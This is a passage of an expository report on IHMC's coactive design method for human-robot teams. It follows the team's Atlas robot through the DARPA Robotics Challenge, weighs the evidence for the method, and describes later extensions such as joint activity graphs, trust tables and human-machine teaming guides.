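Atlas also couldn't turn its head from side to side, which made it hard to get through doors and work among debris. IHMC put wide-angle cameras on the robot's chest and projected their images onto the inside of a virtual dome around the view from the head, so the operator could look to the side. The team also coloured joints on the screen when they neared their limits.

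As the tasks grew more complicated, the team added functions to its virtual objects. An operator could line up a virtual door with the real one, click on it and tell the robot to walk through. The software calculated the robot's path from points attached to the virtual door, so moving that door also moved the path.

Some of the lessons had more to do with hardware than with interfaces. The tendons that moved the fingers of the robot's hands kept breaking, so wherever it could, the team replaced the hands with simple hooks, which could do less but were more reliable. It used two hooks for the doors, two hands for the debris, and one of each for the wall, the hose and the valves.

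Another problem was that the walking software wasn't ready in time for a qualifying round. The team connected its own interface to the control software that Boston Dynamics supplied with the robot, and qualified that way. The interface and the software did not match perfectly, and Boston Dynamics had to help. Still, the team had replaced the software that kept the robot upright while keeping the operator's side largely in place. This was a practical, if messy, example of Johnson and colleagues' earlier argument that designers can separate the teamwork between a person and a robot from the way the robot does its own work.

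### Second at the Trials

IHMC placed second in the Trials, behind Schaft, a Japanese team that had built its own robot, and was the highest-placed team using Atlas. It also won "best of" awards for two of the eight tasks. Robohub later reported that the robots relied heavily on remote control at this stage and that tethers caught them when they fell.

IHMC decided from the start to skip the driving task because it needed too much preparation. The team had a practice ladder but ran out of time to use it, and scored nothing on the ladder task. It was pleasantly surprised to earn all four points on the hose task, which it had completed only once in the laboratory.

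The team expected full marks on the valves, but the robot fell. Atlas had to squat to turn them, which pushed its knees close to their maximum force, and the team knew the right knee was faulty. The operators forgot to make the robot stand up before it walked, and the knee collapsed.

A purely technical view of observability doesn't explain the knee incident well, because the operators already had the information they needed but failed to remember it at the right moment. The ninth of the ten challenges, helping to manage the team's attention, describes the problem better. A warning when someone ordered a squatting robot to walk would have been more useful than another display of the knee's condition.

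### Two falls and a second attempt at the Finals

By the Finals, the robots had to complete all the tasks in a single one-hour run. WRVO's *At DARPA Challenge, Robots (Slowly) Move Toward Better Disaster Recovery* (2015) reported that 23 robots competed in Pomona, California, for a first prize of $2 million. The robots started the run by driving a small utility vehicle and ended it by climbing a flight of stairs.

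Atlas was too big for the driver's seat, so IHMC had it drive from the passenger's side. The team clamped a sprung handle to the steering wheel, added a second pedal that worked the accelerator through a hydraulic line, and attached a step to the side of the vehicle for getting out. It also put a chequerboard pattern on the bonnet so the software could work out the robot's position in the car without the operator's help.

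IHMC used more automation of this kind than before, explaining that the time limit and the restrictions on communication made more autonomy necessary. It also added tools based on computer vision and a microphone to help the operator find things. The coactive approach therefore did not limit the team to the minimal autonomy of the first stage, and the balance shifted as speed became more important.

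The robot fell twice on the first day. The first fall happened on a pile of tilted cinder blocks, when it took a long step forward and down. Atlas's ankles don't bend far enough for such a step with the usual settings, so the team had a special configuration in which the robot leaned forward and stood taller. The operators did not realise that this step required it, so the ankle reached its limit and the robot fell backwards.

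The virtual arm would have turned red if the operator had asked for an impossible reach. She needed a similar forecast for the ankle, showing whether the robot could make this step with its current settings. IHMC had built the virtual arm because people can't be expected to work out the limits of a robot's joints by eye.

The second fall, on the stairs, had several causes. The team was short of time and rushing, the robot was swaying (possibly because of the first fall), and the stair-climbing software contained a bug. *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, draws on reports from the teams and notes that IHMC missed the bug despite trying to follow excellent software engineering practice. According to the paper, the robot did not hold the handrail because the force sensors in its wrists were faulty and friction in its arms made it difficult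 to control how hard it gripped or pushed.

IHMC finished the first day with seven of the eight points. The falls had shifted part of the robot's chest and thrown off its calibration, so the team decided to go slowly on the second day. It completed all eight tasks in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. In the laboratory, it had done everything except the driving in under 40 minutes. The run earned second place and $1 million. The South Korean team KAIST won, and Tartan Rescue, from Carnegie Mellon University, came third. According to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *DARPA Challenge Lessons Feed New Projects*, only three teams' robots completed all eight tasks within the hour.

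The robot had one more mishap after its run. Popular Science's *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust* describes how the team had it walk in a triumphant circle at the top of the stairs. Its hip was damaged from the day before, and it began to lurch to one side. The crowd shouted, but the operators were in a garage out of earshot, and the robot fell.

### The people around the operator

Four people ran the robot in the Finals. Carff was the primary operator and the only one who controlled the robot directly. Duncan Calvert was the co-pilot, and Johnson and Pratt planned the run and decided the order of the tasks. One of them also stayed in radio contact with the team members near the robot, who confirmed each point.

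Calvert read from a checklist that the team had compiled from its mistakes in practice, and called out reminders before each step. His job was also to step in if Carff was about to make a mistake. IHMC reported that it had collected data on this arrangement and found that a co-pilot could prevent many failures, but its report to DARPA gives no figures.

The checklist addressed the kind of error that had lost the team points since the simulation, such as a handbrake left on or a robot that walked off without standing up. In the terms of the interdependence analysis table, the co-pilot was a supporting team member for the operator. The hose table had columns for only the operator and the robot, so it couldn't show this relationship. A designer could add a column for a co-pilot, but would have to think of operators as needing support from each other as well as from the machine.

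The other leading teams had the same trouble. Atkeson and colleagues found that each of the top six made at least one major operator error that led to a fall, a long delay, a reset or a failed task. They concluded that improving human-robot interaction was the most cost-effective way to make such robots perform better.

Atkeson and colleagues also thought that interfaces should show less and offer fewer choices, and suggested that the best one might be a large green "go" button and a much larger red "stop" button. IHMC's interface, by contrast, had movable views, virtual objects and several ways to do most things. The two approaches are hard to reconcile completely. In the hose task, the joint-level control that operators hardly ever used rescued three runs, yet every extra control adds a choice to make under pressure. Atkeson and colleagues also saw a case for more control, reporting that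 operators wanted to control their robots at many levels and to switch quickly between them.

IHMC managed this complexity largely by practising. In the last couple of weeks before the Finals, its operators practised several times a day in conditions close to the competition. This is reasonable for a contest with eight known tasks, but less so for a fire brigade that might use its robot twice a year.

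### What the team took from the competition

*Seven Cardinal Virtues for Human-Machine Teamwork* (2014), by several members of the coactive design group, discusses teamwork lessons from the earlier stages. The team's second field report, *Team IHMC's Lessons Learned from the DARPA Robotics Challenge* (Johnson, Shrewsbury and colleagues, 2017), covers the whole competition, including lessons about hardware, software and the integration of people and robots. It describes refinements that helped the designers connect theories of human-machine interaction to what they built and to the data they collected. Johnson and colleagues acknowledged that the schedule had left little room for experiments.

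IHMC's main conclusion about hardware was that engineers underestimate how hard it is to move from simulation to a real robot. It nevertheless praised Boston Dynamics' Atlas as extremely robust. Atkeson and colleagues, whose team used the same model, reported that theirs typically ran for hours or at most days between failures. Two designers could therefore reasonably have coloured the same robot differently in an analysis table.

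IHMC credited much of its success in software to assuming that things would break. The team could restart one part of the system without bringing down the rest, and it scored full marks in one simulated hose run even though the operator's interface crashed. Its engineers also recorded everything the robot did and synchronised the data with video, so they could replay a fall and find out whether a bug, a mechanical fault or a mistaken assumption had caused it. The interface also gave the operator several ways to recover, because the team expected the first one to fail sometimes.

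After the Finals, IHMC spent another year making Atlas more autonomous. It built a library of simple behaviours, such as walking to a place or grasping an object, and combined them into longer ones. In one demonstration, the robot found balls on the floor and picked them up by itself. Each behaviour had what IHMC called a coactive layer, which showed the operator what the robot was doing and planned to do next. If she saw a planned footstep in a bad place, she could pause the behaviour, move the footstep and let the robot continue.

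The new behaviours still use an editable script, but the robot now generates the steps that a person used to record. IHMC said its ultimate goal was for the robot to complete the competition's tasks entirely by itself, fairly reliably. IHMC tested the new behaviours under ideal conditions, with good lighting, flat floors and no interruptions in communication, and concluded that robots were not yet ready for the disaster scenarios envisioned for the competition.

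## Do the competition results show that the method works?

IHMC finished first, second and second in the three stages of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Johnson and colleagues gave coactive design part of the credit. In the simulation, IHMC scored 52 of 60 points despite 12 falls. Johnson and colleagues argued that it scored this well because the system could recover from trouble, and that the system could recover because they had designed it for interdependence.

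The competition results show that the method works only if it led the team to build a system it would not have built otherwise, and if that system raised the team's score. Independent observers have provided some evidence that the system raised the score. It is much harder to show that the team would not have built it without the method, because several teams that are not known to have used the method built similar systems.

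IHMC's results were not just luck. If all the teams had been equally good, each would have had less than a 1% chance of finishing in the top two in both the simulation and the Finals. But largely the same team entered all the stages and carried its software forward, so we can't use its repeated success to separate the effect of the method from the effect of the people and the code. We also can't learn from one successful team how often the method would fail to help.

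### Other explanations for IHMC's success

IHMC itself offered other explanations. In its final report to DARPA, it described its progress in walking algorithms as well as coactive interfaces, and called fault-tolerant software a major reason for its success. The walking software was clearly useful without the rest of IHMC's system, because NASA later used it on the Valkyrie robot to help teams in another competition.

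Coactive design may have helped make the walking good. The hose table had shown that the robot would have to balance without help, and the team put a lot of effort into walking as a result. But every team with a two-legged robot had an obvious reason to stop it falling over, so this team might have made the same effort without the table.

IHMC also had good engineering support. It had used Atlassian's commercial tools for tracking and testing software for years, and Atlassian lent it an engineer who worked as a regular member of the team. Johnson and colleagues said that their earlier work on drones, funded by the US Air Force's research laboratory, had laid the foundation for their success in the simulation. The operators also practised a great deal, which would probably have helped with any interface.

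Chance still affected individual results, particularly in the Finals. IHMC estimated that it succeeded at each task more than 80% of the time, both in the laboratory and in practice at the competition. If the true rate was 90% for each of the eight tasks and failures were independent, the team would complete all eight in 43% of its runs and would do so at least once in two days 68% of the time. At 80% per task, these figures would be 17% and 31%. A team as good as IHMC could easily have finished with seven points and a lower place.

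Repairs also affected the results. In *No Falls, No Resets*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues compared the three leading teams that used the Atlas robot, IHMC, MIT and their own team from Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Carnegie Mellon (WPI-CMU). IHMC and MIT both made operator errors on the first day. Boston Dynamics, which did all the repairs, fixed the damage from IHMC's two falls, but MIT's robot was harder to repair and the team did worse on the second day.

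IHMC was one of only three teams to complete all eight tasks within an hour. Its result is more impressive because its robot had to walk, with small feet and ankles that didn't bend far enough. The other two teams, KAIST and Tartan Rescue, had robots that combined limbs with wheels or tracks. Atkeson and colleagues found that such robots did very well on flat floors with light debris.

### What independent observers found

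DARPA chose Boston Engineering, a product development company, to lead a team of independent researchers studying how the teams worked with their robots. The researchers watched all 23 robots on the field and sat in the control rooms of the 20 teams that agreed to take part. Norton, Ober and colleagues (2017) described these observations in *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*.

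The researchers described each team's robot, operator strategies, control methods and sensor fusion (combining data from several sensors in one display). They divided each task into subtasks and classified these by how complex the movement or handling was. They recorded the number of attempts, the time taken and the critical incidents, and correlated these with the teams' characteristics.

Norton and colleagues concluded that a combination of characteristics helped performance, including a balance between the operator's capabilities and the robot's, and several fused displays with different reference frames. For example, some views might stay fixed to the robot while others did not.

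IHMC's interface fits this description well, because it had one view from the robot and another that the operator could move. The finding therefore somewhat supports the claim that features like IHMC's raised scores.

The finding about balance is less helpful for choosing between theories, because someone who believed in function allocation would also expect a good balance to help. To support coactive design in particular, the researchers would have had to measure how well the parties could observe, predict and direct each other, and show that these abilities predicted performance better than the division of tasks did.

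An earlier study of the Trials, by Yanco, Norton and colleagues (2015), found that teams did better with more sensor fusion, fewer operators and more automation. The automation result may be consistent with coactive design, whose developers had argued that extra autonomy can make a team worse when it leaves the operator unable to follow the machine. Robots at the Trials still relied heavily on remote control, so most teams probably had plenty of tedious work to automate before this became their main problem.

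IHMC's history fits this reading, because the team automated more for the Finals, when it had less time. But the result also fits the simpler view that automation just helps. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to compare teams whose robots were equally automated but whose operators differed in how well they could follow and correct the robots.

The result about operators is harder to fit with IHMC's experience. Boston Engineering's *Human-Robot Interaction (HRI) Guidelines and Best Practices* advises designers to minimise the number of operators. IHMC had four people running its robot in the Finals and believed that the co-pilot prevented many failures. Only one of the four controlled the robot directly, so IHMC may have avoided the worst coordination problems. It is also possible that good interfaces need fewer people, in which case the small crews would result from good design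 rather than cause good performance.

These correlations come from 20 teams, so a correlation has to be larger than about 0.44 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and the study could easily miss a moderate effect. If researchers test many characteristics that don't matter, about one in 20 will still appear significant. Teams with more money and experience may also have built both better displays and better robots. The correlations are still better evidence than IHMC's own account, because the observers compared many teams and had not designed any of the systems.

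### What the other teams built

The fairest comparison available is among the teams that used Atlas, since they had the same robot. But their designs and luck differed in several ways that had little to do with teamwork.

| | IHMC | MIT | WPI-CMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the robot an object | Operator lines up a virtual object with the real one | Operator clicks on the object | Operator marks the object with a line, and software works out its location |
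| Response to a threat to balance | Operator hears beeps, then the arms stop automatically | Robot takes a recovery step or braces itself | Robot freezes and the operator takes over |
| Using the drill | One hand, successful on both days | Two hands, skipped on the first day after a fall broke a forearm | Two hands, failed on both days |
| Falls during the two scored runs | Two | At least one | None |

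MIT's team had nearly the opposite philosophy. According to Popular Science's *For Autonomous Robots, The School of Hard Knocks Is In Session*, team leader Russ Tedrake pushed for autonomy even where more frequent human input might have finished the job faster. For example, a person might click on the tool the robot should use, and the robot would do the rest.

MIT still let its operators take part. The task execution system in its interface worked through prepared sequences of steps and let the operator review the plans that the software produced. This resembles IHMC's editable scripts, although MIT developed its system while trying to automate as much as it could.

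WPI-CMU's operators could command a whole task, part of a task, or a single joint. When the robot drove the car, the operator steered and chose a speed, and the robot worked the pedal to hold that speed. The team first had the operator control the pedal, but people found this difficult, while steering was easy even with a considerable delay. An interdependence analysis would probably have led to the same arrangement.

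The team's most successful feature was its safety code, which predicted falls. A standard way to judge balance is the capture point, the place where a walking robot would have to put its foot to come to a stop. WPI-CMU corrected it for anything pushing on the robot. In a simplified form:

corrected capture point = position of the centre of mass + speed × √(height ÷ g) + push × height ÷ weight

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, and the height is that of the robot's centre of mass. Suppose a robot weighs 1,600 newtons (about 160 kg), has its centre of mass 1 m up, and is drifting backwards at 10 cm a second. The speed term moves its capture point back by about 3 cm. If a drill stuck in a wall is also pushing it backwards with a force of 50 newtons, the last term adds another 3 cm, so a robot that ignored the push would account for only about half of the shift.

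If the corrected point left a safe region between the feet during a handling task, the robot stopped moving its arms and kept its balance until the operator worked out what to do. This happened in the second run of the Finals, when the robot's right forearm failed as it began to cut, which wedged the drill into the wall and pushed the robot backwards. The code froze the robot, and the operator recovered it.

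On the first day, the operators noticed that a foot had landed across two cinder blocks. They stopped the robot, worked out a recovery and got it moving again. In the other case the machine detected the problem, but both times the robot was still standing and could take instructions.

IHMC had a similar safeguard. Beeps warned the operator when the robot's capture point was about 2 cm off, and became more frequent as the error increased. At 4 cm, the software stopped the arms and cleared the queued movements. IHMC told Atkeson and colleagues that this greatly reduced the demand on operators' attention, because operators no longer had to preview every motion and check repeatedly for collisions.

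Other teams had similar ideas. Team ViGIR, a multinational group that also used Atlas, worked on template-based manipulation, in which an operator aligns a stored model of an object with what the robot's sensors detect. This resembles IHMC's virtual hose. To turn valves, another team moved from autonomy to what it called cooperative traded control, in which the operators and the robot pass control back and forth.

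### What the similarities imply

Atkeson and colleagues were surprised by how much the teams had in common, especially the leading Atlas teams. Operators indicated targets, software planned footsteps that people could correct, and the robots balanced by themselves. No robot was fully autonomous, even for a single task, and none was fully under remote control.

They had asked the teams about autonomy partly because Japanese newspapers blamed a lack of it for Japan's disappointing results. If the leading teams used about the same amount of autonomy, it can't explain much of the difference in their scores. The same applies to support for interdependence. If MIT and WPI-CMU also let their operators see, check and correct the robot's plans, then IHMC's advantage over them must have come partly from something else.

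The robots' hands are a good candidate for explaining the difference in scores. Atkeson and colleagues called WPI-CMU's two-handed drill strategy a huge mistake, because the robots' new electric forearms were so unreliable that both seldom worked at once. WPI-CMU scored 14 of 16 points over the two days. It lost both points on the drill, one because of a mistake in the program's design and the other because of a broken forearm. IHMC, which used a one-handed strategy, scored 15, so the broken forearm alone could account for the gap.

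Pace may also have affected the results. WPI-CMU planned from the start to go slowly enough to avoid falls, and its first run ended with only about 30 seconds left. IHMC adopted the same "slow and steady" approach on its second day, and that run earned it second place.

How the teams rank also depends on what a disaster robot should be able to do. Atkeson and colleagues argued that a robot is useless if people have to rescue it. Of the teams that tried every task, they thought only WPI-CMU and Tartan Rescue would have been useful, or perhaps even survived, if nobody could reach the robots. They had an obvious interest in this criterion, but it is reasonable for a robot meant for nuclear accidents. IHMC needed a reset on the first day, and without human help its run would have ended on the cinder blocks.

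The teams faced the same tasks and the same poor communications, and many had the same robot, so their designs may have converged because the answers were fairly obvious. Some teams may also have learned from IHMC, which won the simulated stage two years before the Finals. If so, a comparison at the Finals would understate the method's influence, because those teams would have borrowed its results. The accounts of the other teams don't establish how much they copied.

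Either way, a team could build this kind of system without using coactive design. Johnson and colleagues had admitted that a creative designer could have invented their mechanisms. The method could still have been worth using if it got IHMC there sooner or with fewer mistakes. The valve-turning team started with more autonomy and then changed its approach, and a method that let designers skip that first stage would save them a lot of work. But IHMC went through a similar stage when it tried to automate the hose grasp with a script the operator could not alter.

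### What the record supports

The competition does show that engineers can use the method under pressure. IHMC had only nine months to prepare for the simulation, but still found it worthwhile to analyse who could do what and to build several ways of doing the same task. This counts in the method's favour, because busy engineers often drop methods that slow them down.

The team's work also shows that a designer can use the interdependence table to trace a feature back to the reason for it. The table rated both the robot and the operator as able to position the hand, but not reliably. The team therefore looked for ways each could help the other, and added a graphic showing the region where the robot's hand could get a proper grip. The operator could turn the hand around an object without losing that grip region, and the team used the same graphic when the robot had to hold the car's roll cage.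 Anyone who later wanted to remove the graphic could check the table to see which problem might return.

Johnson and colleagues also claimed that the method saved development time by helping them decide what not to build. This is plausible, because they left out automatic recognition of the hose and still did very well on the hose task. However, they did not publish the hours they spent on the analysis or estimate how long the alternatives would have taken. Any experienced team short of time might also have let a person find the hose, and most teams at the Finals had their operators locate the objects.

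The published analysis covers only part of the work and appeared after the simulated competition. A reader can't always tell which cells in the table guided a decision and which explained it afterwards. The failure of the first grasping script suggests that at least some of the explanations came later.

The competition provides almost no evidence that coactive design works better than other methods, such as interviewing experts and analysing their tasks, or than no formal method. No experiment published up to 2026 seems to have compared teams that used coactive design with teams that designed the same system without it. The laboratory experiments with Blocks World for Teams and similar games compared different machine partners rather than different ways of designing them.

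### A study that would settle it

A fair test would have to randomly assign design teams, rather than operators, to different methods. One group of teams would use coactive design with its table. A second would interview experts and write requirements based on what they said, as MITRE's guide recommends. A third would work however it liked. All would get the same simulated robot, walking software and number of weeks, and the first two groups would spend equal time learning their methods. This would remove the two largest confounds, the quality of IHMC's walking software and the experience of its staff.

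The operators should be people who had no part in the design and get a fixed amount of training. IHMC's operators knew their system very well, so they may have made up for gaps in the interface that a firefighter could not. The researchers should also introduce faults that the designers don't know about, such as a hand that slips or a sensor that drifts, because the main claim for coactive design is that it makes teams better at recovering from failures.

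Researchers comparing the methods would record whether each team finished, how long it took, how often it recovered, and whether the operator could say what the robot was doing. Assessors who did not know which method a team had used would separately list the ways its operator could see, anticipate and correct the robot. If coactive design produced more of these features without improving results, the method would be working as intended but the theory behind it would be wrong. If the features helped but every group built them equally often, there would be no need for the method, even though the theory was right.

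Comparing the methods experimentally would be difficult because it would take so many teams. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one standard deviation between two methods, which is a large effect, researchers would need about 17 teams per method. For three methods, that is 51 teams, more than twice the number that competed in the Finals. Detecting a difference half as large would take about 64 teams per method. That many humanoid robots would be too expensive, but student teams could spend a few weeks designing for a simpler simulated robot, although this would be less realistic.

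If the records of the 20 teams in the Finals study still exist, researchers could use them for a cheaper test. People who did not know the results could rate each interface for observability, predictability and directability, and the researchers could check whether the ratings predict falls and delays among teams with similar robots. With so few teams, they could detect only a strong relationship. They would learn whether the features that coactive design recommends are linked to better results, but not whether designers need the method to find those features.

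## How has interdependence analysis been extended, and who uses it?

The interdependence analysis table helps a designer before a team starts work, but it can't help a robot decide what to do when a teammate drops out. Its colours also record only what each party is able to do, not whether anyone would trust them to do it. Researchers at IHMC have since developed a structure that software agents can use while they work, and researchers at IHMC and Delft have added trust to the table. People elsewhere have borrowed parts of coactive design, mostly its three requirements.

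### Joint activity graphs

A joint activity graph breaks a job into smaller activities, as the left-hand columns of the table do, and adds the information that software needs to carry it out. Vignati, Johnson and colleagues at IHMC developed it in *Interdependence design principles in practice* (2022) because most engineers still programmed robots with tools meant for one agent at a time. One such tool is the behaviour tree, a branching set of instructions first used to control characters in video games. The robot typically runs through the tree several times a second, and the tree does not record what the robot was doing or who else was involved.

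Each activity in a joint activity graph has five parts. An invented delivery by a hospital robot illustrates them:

| Part | What it holds | In the delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Children | The smaller activities that make up this one | Load the rack, plan a route, follow the route |
| Inputs | The information the activity needs | Which rack, where to take it, which corridors are closed |
| Outputs | What the activity produces | Whether the samples arrived |
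| Synthesis function | The rule for combining the children's results | The delivery succeeds only if all three children succeed |
| Bindings | The links that carry information between activities | The planned route goes to "follow the route" |

The graph contains no performers, supporters or colours, because Vignati and colleagues wanted one graph to work for many different teams. A separate program, the JAG engine (from the initials of the graph), works out who is doing what during the job. Each agent can run its own engine, or one engine can serve the whole team. A human team member would see proposals on a screen and could accept them, reject them or suggest something else.

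The engine tracks participation, meaning which agents are working on which activity. It also distinguishes two agents sharing one job, such as two porters moving one bed, from two agents doing separate jobs of the same kind, such as two porters moving a bed each.

Agents use this record to reassign work. If a hospital robot breaks down while carrying a rack, the other robots' engines show that nobody is following the route to the laboratory and that the delivery can't succeed unless somebody does. The robot favoured by the team's strategy, perhaps the nearest, then takes over. A designer with only the table could learn in advance that another robot was able to help, but she would have to program the handover herself.

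Agents can also use the bindings to work out who needs a piece of information. Under Vignati and colleagues' rule, information is relevant to an activity if the activity is in progress and the information matches one of its inputs, or an input to something that fed into it. If a nurse reports that a corridor has closed, a robot following a route needs to know, because its route came from a planning step that used the list of closed corridors, but a robot that is charging doesn't. The rule should reduce coordination effort, the challenge that coactive design had handled least well, because agents no longer have to share all information with one another.

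But an agent can recognise news as relevant only if the designer listed that kind of information as an input. If she forgot to list closed corridors, the robot would drive up to a locked door. Much of the optional help people give each other is help that nobody listed, like the nurse noticing half-empty tubes while checking labels. Vignati and colleagues found that a team adapted better the more inputs its activities had, so the designer still has to think of those inputs beforehand.

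She also has to decide how finely to divide each activity. If grasping an object is a single step, the robot's teammates can't see or correct anything inside it, which was the problem with IHMC's first script for picking up the hose. Vignati and colleagues suggested that a graph might treat a person's grasp as one step but split a robot's into parts, such as finding the object and choosing an approach, because robots need more help with those parts.

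### Capture the flag

Vignati and colleagues tried out the graphs in a game of capture the flag, as part of CREATE, a DARPA programme on teams of machines that work without central control. Each side had drones and "smart mines". Drones could find the enemy's flag and carry it home, and could send enemy drones back to their base by outnumbering them. The mines could also send enemy drones back, but they couldn't move, so drones had to carry them into position.

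The researchers chose these rules to mix different kinds of interdependence. One drone could bring back the flag alone, extra drones made mine-laying faster, and knocking out an enemy drone took several drones at once. Drones and mines could detect only what was nearby, so sharing information helped.

In simulation, the teams ranged from two drones and three mines to 20 drones and three mines. Space and safety limited the games with real hardware to five or six agents a side, but every game used the same graph.

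The agents reassigned themselves. When the enemy sent home the drones that were going for the flag, others detected that nobody was doing that job and took it on. Two drones often tried to place the same mine, but they could detect the clash from the participation record, and one would pick another mine. Which one switched depended on who had come first and who was closer. Singh and colleagues' software agents had similar trouble in BW4T.

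Drones also steered around enemies that only a distant teammate had seen, though the researchers hadn't written a special rule for this. The agents treated a teammate's message like a reading from one of their own sensors, with its own delay and reliability, and replanned their paths the same way for both.

Some reassignments went wrong at first. A drone carrying a mine switched to the flag when that job became vacant. It kept trying to pick up the flag but couldn't, because it was still holding the mine. The researchers found that some activities need a clean-up procedure, such as putting down a load, before an agent can safely abandon them. A designer who had listed only the drones' capacities could easily have missed this, because the drone could do either job.

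Vignati and colleagues concluded that teams without central control did at least as well as centrally controlled ones, and coped better with lost communications and lost members. However, they gave no scores, number of games or statistics to support this. They also didn't compare the graph with a behaviour tree or another way of programming the same agents. Every game used the same graph, apparently on both sides, so the wins and losses couldn't show whether the graph helped. The demonstration is good evidence that one graph can run teams of very different sizes, and that team members can take over each other's work.

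No people played, so the games did not test the problem that coactive design started with. A drone that changes jobs quickly may work well with other drones but confuse a person, who can't read a participation record as fast. Vignati and colleagues also described a project in DARPA's ASIST programme in which software uses the graphs to follow a human search and rescue team. The software aims to predict errors and step in to prevent them. They reported some initial success but no figures.

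### Adding trust to the table

Trust matters where one party relies on another, so a list of a team's dependencies also shows where its members need to trust each other. Johnson and Bradshaw made this connection in a 2021 book chapter, *The Role of Interdependence in Trust*, and added trust to the analysis table. According to Centeio Jorge and colleagues at Delft, this version covers only trust in the performer and treats it as a single quality. They wanted to split trust into parts that would be easier to judge and update.

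They defined trust as a belief that someone will do a task successfully in a particular context. Following Castelfranchi and Falcone, they divided this belief into three questions. Can the party do the task? Will it, given its intentions and preferences? And do external factors, such as rules, resources and workload, allow it?

A party's willingness may depend on its role. For example, someone may be happy to carry a light box alone and a heavy one with a robot, but not want a robot's help with a light one. A designer who considered only capacity might have the robot help anyway, which would make the job slower and more annoying.

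The question about external factors returns to a distinction the group drew in 2004 between actions a party can perform and actions the rules permit. Under the 2014 definitions, a robot that can carry controlled drugs is coded green as a performer even in a hospital that forbids it to carry them.

Centeio Jorge and colleagues illustrated their table with a person and a machine making fries, where the machine may not hold a knife. Under that rule, the entry for chopping the potatoes looks like this:

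| Who chops | Can they? | Will they? | Do external factors allow it? | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The human alone | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | Yes |
| The machine alone | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | No |
| Both together | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | No |

The analyst fills in the nine ticks and crosses, and the table automatically works out which arrangements are feasible, including those in which one party supports the other. A single cross rules out an arrangement, so the human has to chop alone. A designer can also see from the position of the cross what kind of change would help. A better robot arm would make no difference here, but the hospital robot's designers, for example, could ask for a change in the rules. Centeio Jorge and colleagues noted that a machine might be allowed to hold a knife when no people are nearby.

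The peeling example was harder to understand. The person in it didn't want to peel potatoes alone but was willing to do it with the machine. One member of the focus group that tested the table couldn't see why it listed peeling as a possible joint task when the person didn't want to do it. The group also had trouble keeping the three questions separate. Another participant didn't know how to judge somebody's intention to do a task without considering the external factors too.

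Participants valued the column for external factors. One thought it would matter more as regulation increased, since the EU's AI Act might rule out a machine that was able and willing to do a task. But one participant would not use the table in rapidly changing situations. If a rule or a person's workload changes, somebody has to fill in the cells again. Centeio Jorge and colleagues suggested writing the context into the task, as in "hold a knife when a human is around".

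The interviews and the focus group collected opinions about the table, but did not test whether teams designed with it worked better or whether people's trust better matched the machine's trustworthiness. The researchers also acknowledged that their table does not represent uncertainty or risk. If a nurse can always open the ward door for a robot but is free to come only 60% of the time, an analyst might well tick all three of her cells, and the robot would still get stuck on four deliveries in ten.

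Centeio Jorge and colleagues hope that software agents will eventually fill in and update such tables themselves. A robot could then explain that it had fried the vegetables because it believed its partner was unwilling or unable to do so. Such explanations might help people understand the robot's decisions, but the robot would have to keep a record of how willing it thinks each colleague is, which some people would not welcome.

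### Engineering guides and aviation

MITRE published its human-machine teaming guide in 2018, with a co-author from the US Air Force's research laboratory. MITRE staff had found plenty of published advice on teaming, but designers of working systems rarely used it. They collected the advice into general requirements under ten themes, including observability, predictability and directability. Other themes include common ground, directing attention and calibrated trust, which means knowing when to rely on a machine. To support calibrated trust, a targeting system might tell its user that it is 99% accurate over land but misses 22% of targets over water.

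In coactive design, all three properties apply to both the person and the machine. MITRE narrowed two of them in its guide, where observability is about the person seeing what the machine is doing and directability is about the person redirecting it. Most of what the machine needs from the person comes under other themes. For instance, a requirement that the machine notice signs of a person's status and intentions comes under common ground. MITRE also kept levels of automation, and asks for a way to switch between them to adjust the division of labour.

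The guide cites a paper on coactive design for only one requirement, that designers should understand the interdependencies in the team. It cites none for the requirements under observability, predictability or directability. MITRE drew many of those from other researchers, including David Woods, whose work had also influenced coactive design, so the shared vocabulary is weak evidence that MITRE adopted the method. IHMC's influence is clearer in a requirement that machines have several ways to recover from the same problem, for which the guide cites *Seven Cardinal Virtues*, the group's article on the DARPA Robotics Challenge.

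MITRE has designers find requirements by interviewing experts instead of using a table. They interview at least three to five experts in each role, for about 90 minutes each. A system for a pilot, a co-pilot and a mission manager would take at least nine interviews, or about 13.5 hours, plus time to analyse the notes.

MITRE also supplies a short survey in which users rate a system high, medium or low on most of the themes. It is a quick way to check whether a design has the properties that coactive design recommends, except directability, which the form doesn't cover. The guide has chapters on interviews, analysis, writing requirements and the survey, but none on testing whether systems designed this way perform better.

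*Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023) describes a method for people who design AI assistants for aviation. It comes from SafeTeam, an EU-funded project whose partners include the Turkish airline Pegasus and Spain's aviation safety agency. SafeTeam wrote the method for engineers with little or no training in human factors (HF), the study of how people work with equipment and systems, and hoped to give them 80% of the results for 20% of the cost.

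SafeTeam's method has three phases. Engineers use hierarchical task analysis to describe the existing system and its tasks, then design the division of functions between the person and the assistant, and finally assess the design for risks. SafeTeam lists "OPD" as an abbreviation for observability, predictability and directability, so it treats the three as a set, as coactive design does. But it organises the design phase around function allocation, the approach that coactive design was meant to improve on.

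The purpose of SafeTeam's method is still close to that of Johnson and colleagues. Engineers use it to identify the new coordination demands that an assistant places on the operator, and then make the assistant cooperative enough to compensate. The project refined the method using feedback from two of its use cases, and warned that the method can't ensure safety alone because it deals mainly with people, and less with technology and organisations.

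The National Academies' 2022 report on human-AI teaming recommended that developers observe practitioners in the field and interview them to learn the context in which people will use a system, including how people and machines share the work. A designer could use the findings to fill in an interdependence analysis table, but this advice does not show that the National Academies adopted the table. Their example of a suitable method was cognitive task analysis, which is older than coactive design.

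### A newer way to find failures

Systems engineers have also worked on similar problems without using interdependence analysis. In December 2025, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn of the British company Synoptix published *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, which proposed a way to find failures between people and AI systems early in a project. They based the method on earlier work that represented a person and a machine as two loops that exchange information. In its own loop, each party observes, orients itself, decides and acts.

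The analyst draws both loops in a diagram and marks each point where information crosses from one party to the other. For each crossing, she considers what could go wrong on either side. People may ignore the machine's output or use it for something its designer never intended. The output may be inaccurate or biased, or it may change a lot when the input changes only a little. The analyst then traces each failure to its causes and effects.

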